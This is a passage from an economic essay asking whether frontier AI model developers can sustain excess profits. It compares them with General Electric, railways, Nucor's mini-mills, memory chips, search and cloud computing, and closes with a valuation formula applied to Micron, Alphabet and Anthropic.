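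Industries also differ widely from the economy-wide average. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more than 2.2%, while weather forecasters keep almost nothing. In 2004 Nordhaus thought that internet and software companies might keep even less than others, since competitors could enter easily and information is cheap to copy. That looks wrong for the largest of them, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which now earn over $130 billion a year each because customers stayed even though the products were easy to imitate. In the model, a company also collects a new 7% on each improvement it makes, so a developer could earn far more than the average while AI improves quickly, but would lose that extra income when progress slowed.

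### Choosing the comparison

In June 2026 Huxiu published two commentaries that compared AI with different industries and reached opposite conclusions about model developers. *寻找AI应用的百倍牛股* (2026) compared AI with the electrification of the United States and named model developers as the most likely future giants, with perhaps two or three surviving. Three weeks later, a commentary that compared AI with the solar industry advised readers to avoid expensive companies that sell only models or computing.

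Its model for a winner is General Electric, which formed in a merger in 1892. The author lists five things the company did right: it sold complete systems, bet on a general technology, promoted common standards, engineered its products well and bought up rivals. All five fit the leading AI developers quite well. But the author chose General Electric because it won, so the list can't show which of the five mattered. General Electric's rival Westinghouse also sold complete systems, engineered them well and backed alternating current, which became the standard, yet it went into receivership in 1907.

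The same commentary notes that most railway companies went bankrupt or merged, while the mail-order retailer Sears and the soap maker Procter & Gamble profited from the railways about 20 years later. If the commentary had covered only railways, its lesson would have been to avoid AI developers and wait for companies that profit from AI as Sears did from the railways.

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares open-weight models to the small steel mills that began melting scrap in the 1960s to make rebar, the cheap steel rods inside concrete. The American company Nucor built its first small mill for $6 million, when a traditional steelworks cost $500 million or more. The large companies gave up rebar because it was their least profitable product, and the small mills then moved on to structural steel and sheet. By 1982 the American steel industry was losing over $3 billion a year, and Nucor eventually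 became its largest producer. Open-weight models are moving up in the same way, but the leading AI developers also sell cheap models and, unlike the large steel companies, have not abandoned simple work. The best model also improves every few months, so open-weight developers have to keep improving to catch up, whereas the strength that a steel beam needs hardly changed.

### What the profitable industries had in common

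Asking the same questions of every industry leaves less freedom to pick a comparison. Two features help separate the good industries from the bad, but the number of sellers and falling prices do not. Memory chips and cloud computing both have three large sellers, and prices fell in solar, memory and cloud computing alike.

| Industry | Do customers stay when a rival offers much the same? | Can a newcomer buy the main technology? | Excess returns? |
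|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Rarely | Yes, aircraft | No |
| Solar panels | Rarely | Yes, production lines | Only briefly |
| Memory chips | Rarely | No | Small on average, with deep losses |
| Personal computers | Rarely | Yes, Windows and processors | Dell only |
| PC software and processors | Yes, their programs ran on nothing else | No | Yes |
| Search | Yes, through habit and default settings | No | Yes |
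| Cloud computing | Usually | Servers yes, the software built on them no | Yes |
| Frontier AI models | Rarely for a bare model, perhaps for developers' own tools | Not the newest models, but older abilities are free | Not yet |

In every industry with lasting excess returns, customers stayed when they could have left. This pattern is only a reasonable guess, because it comes from just seven rows of data and anyone who already knows the outcomes can find some feature that fits. It is consistent with the smartphone industry, where Apple kept its customers and the Android makers didn't.

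A developer that sells only a model looks most like a memory-chip maker on these features. It has few rivals at the frontier, makes its own technology, spends enormous sums in advance, and sells a product that customers can easily replace. Governments are also financing AI for reasons other than profit, as they did with solar panels and with memory chips in Asia. This would make a glut more likely.

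An AI company with returns like Micron's would be worth much less than investors now pay. A mature company is worth (*R* − *g*) / (*r* − *g*) times the capital invested in it, where *R* is its return on capital, *g* is its growth rate and *r* is the return investors require. If investors require 10% and the company grows at 4%, the multiple is 1.3 at Micron's 12% return and 4.5 at Alphabet's 31%. Anthropic's market value is more than eight times what investors have put in. Fast growth can justify a higher multiple than a mature company's, but only if new investment earns far more than 10%. At 12%, each new dollar invested adds almost no value, however fast the company grows.
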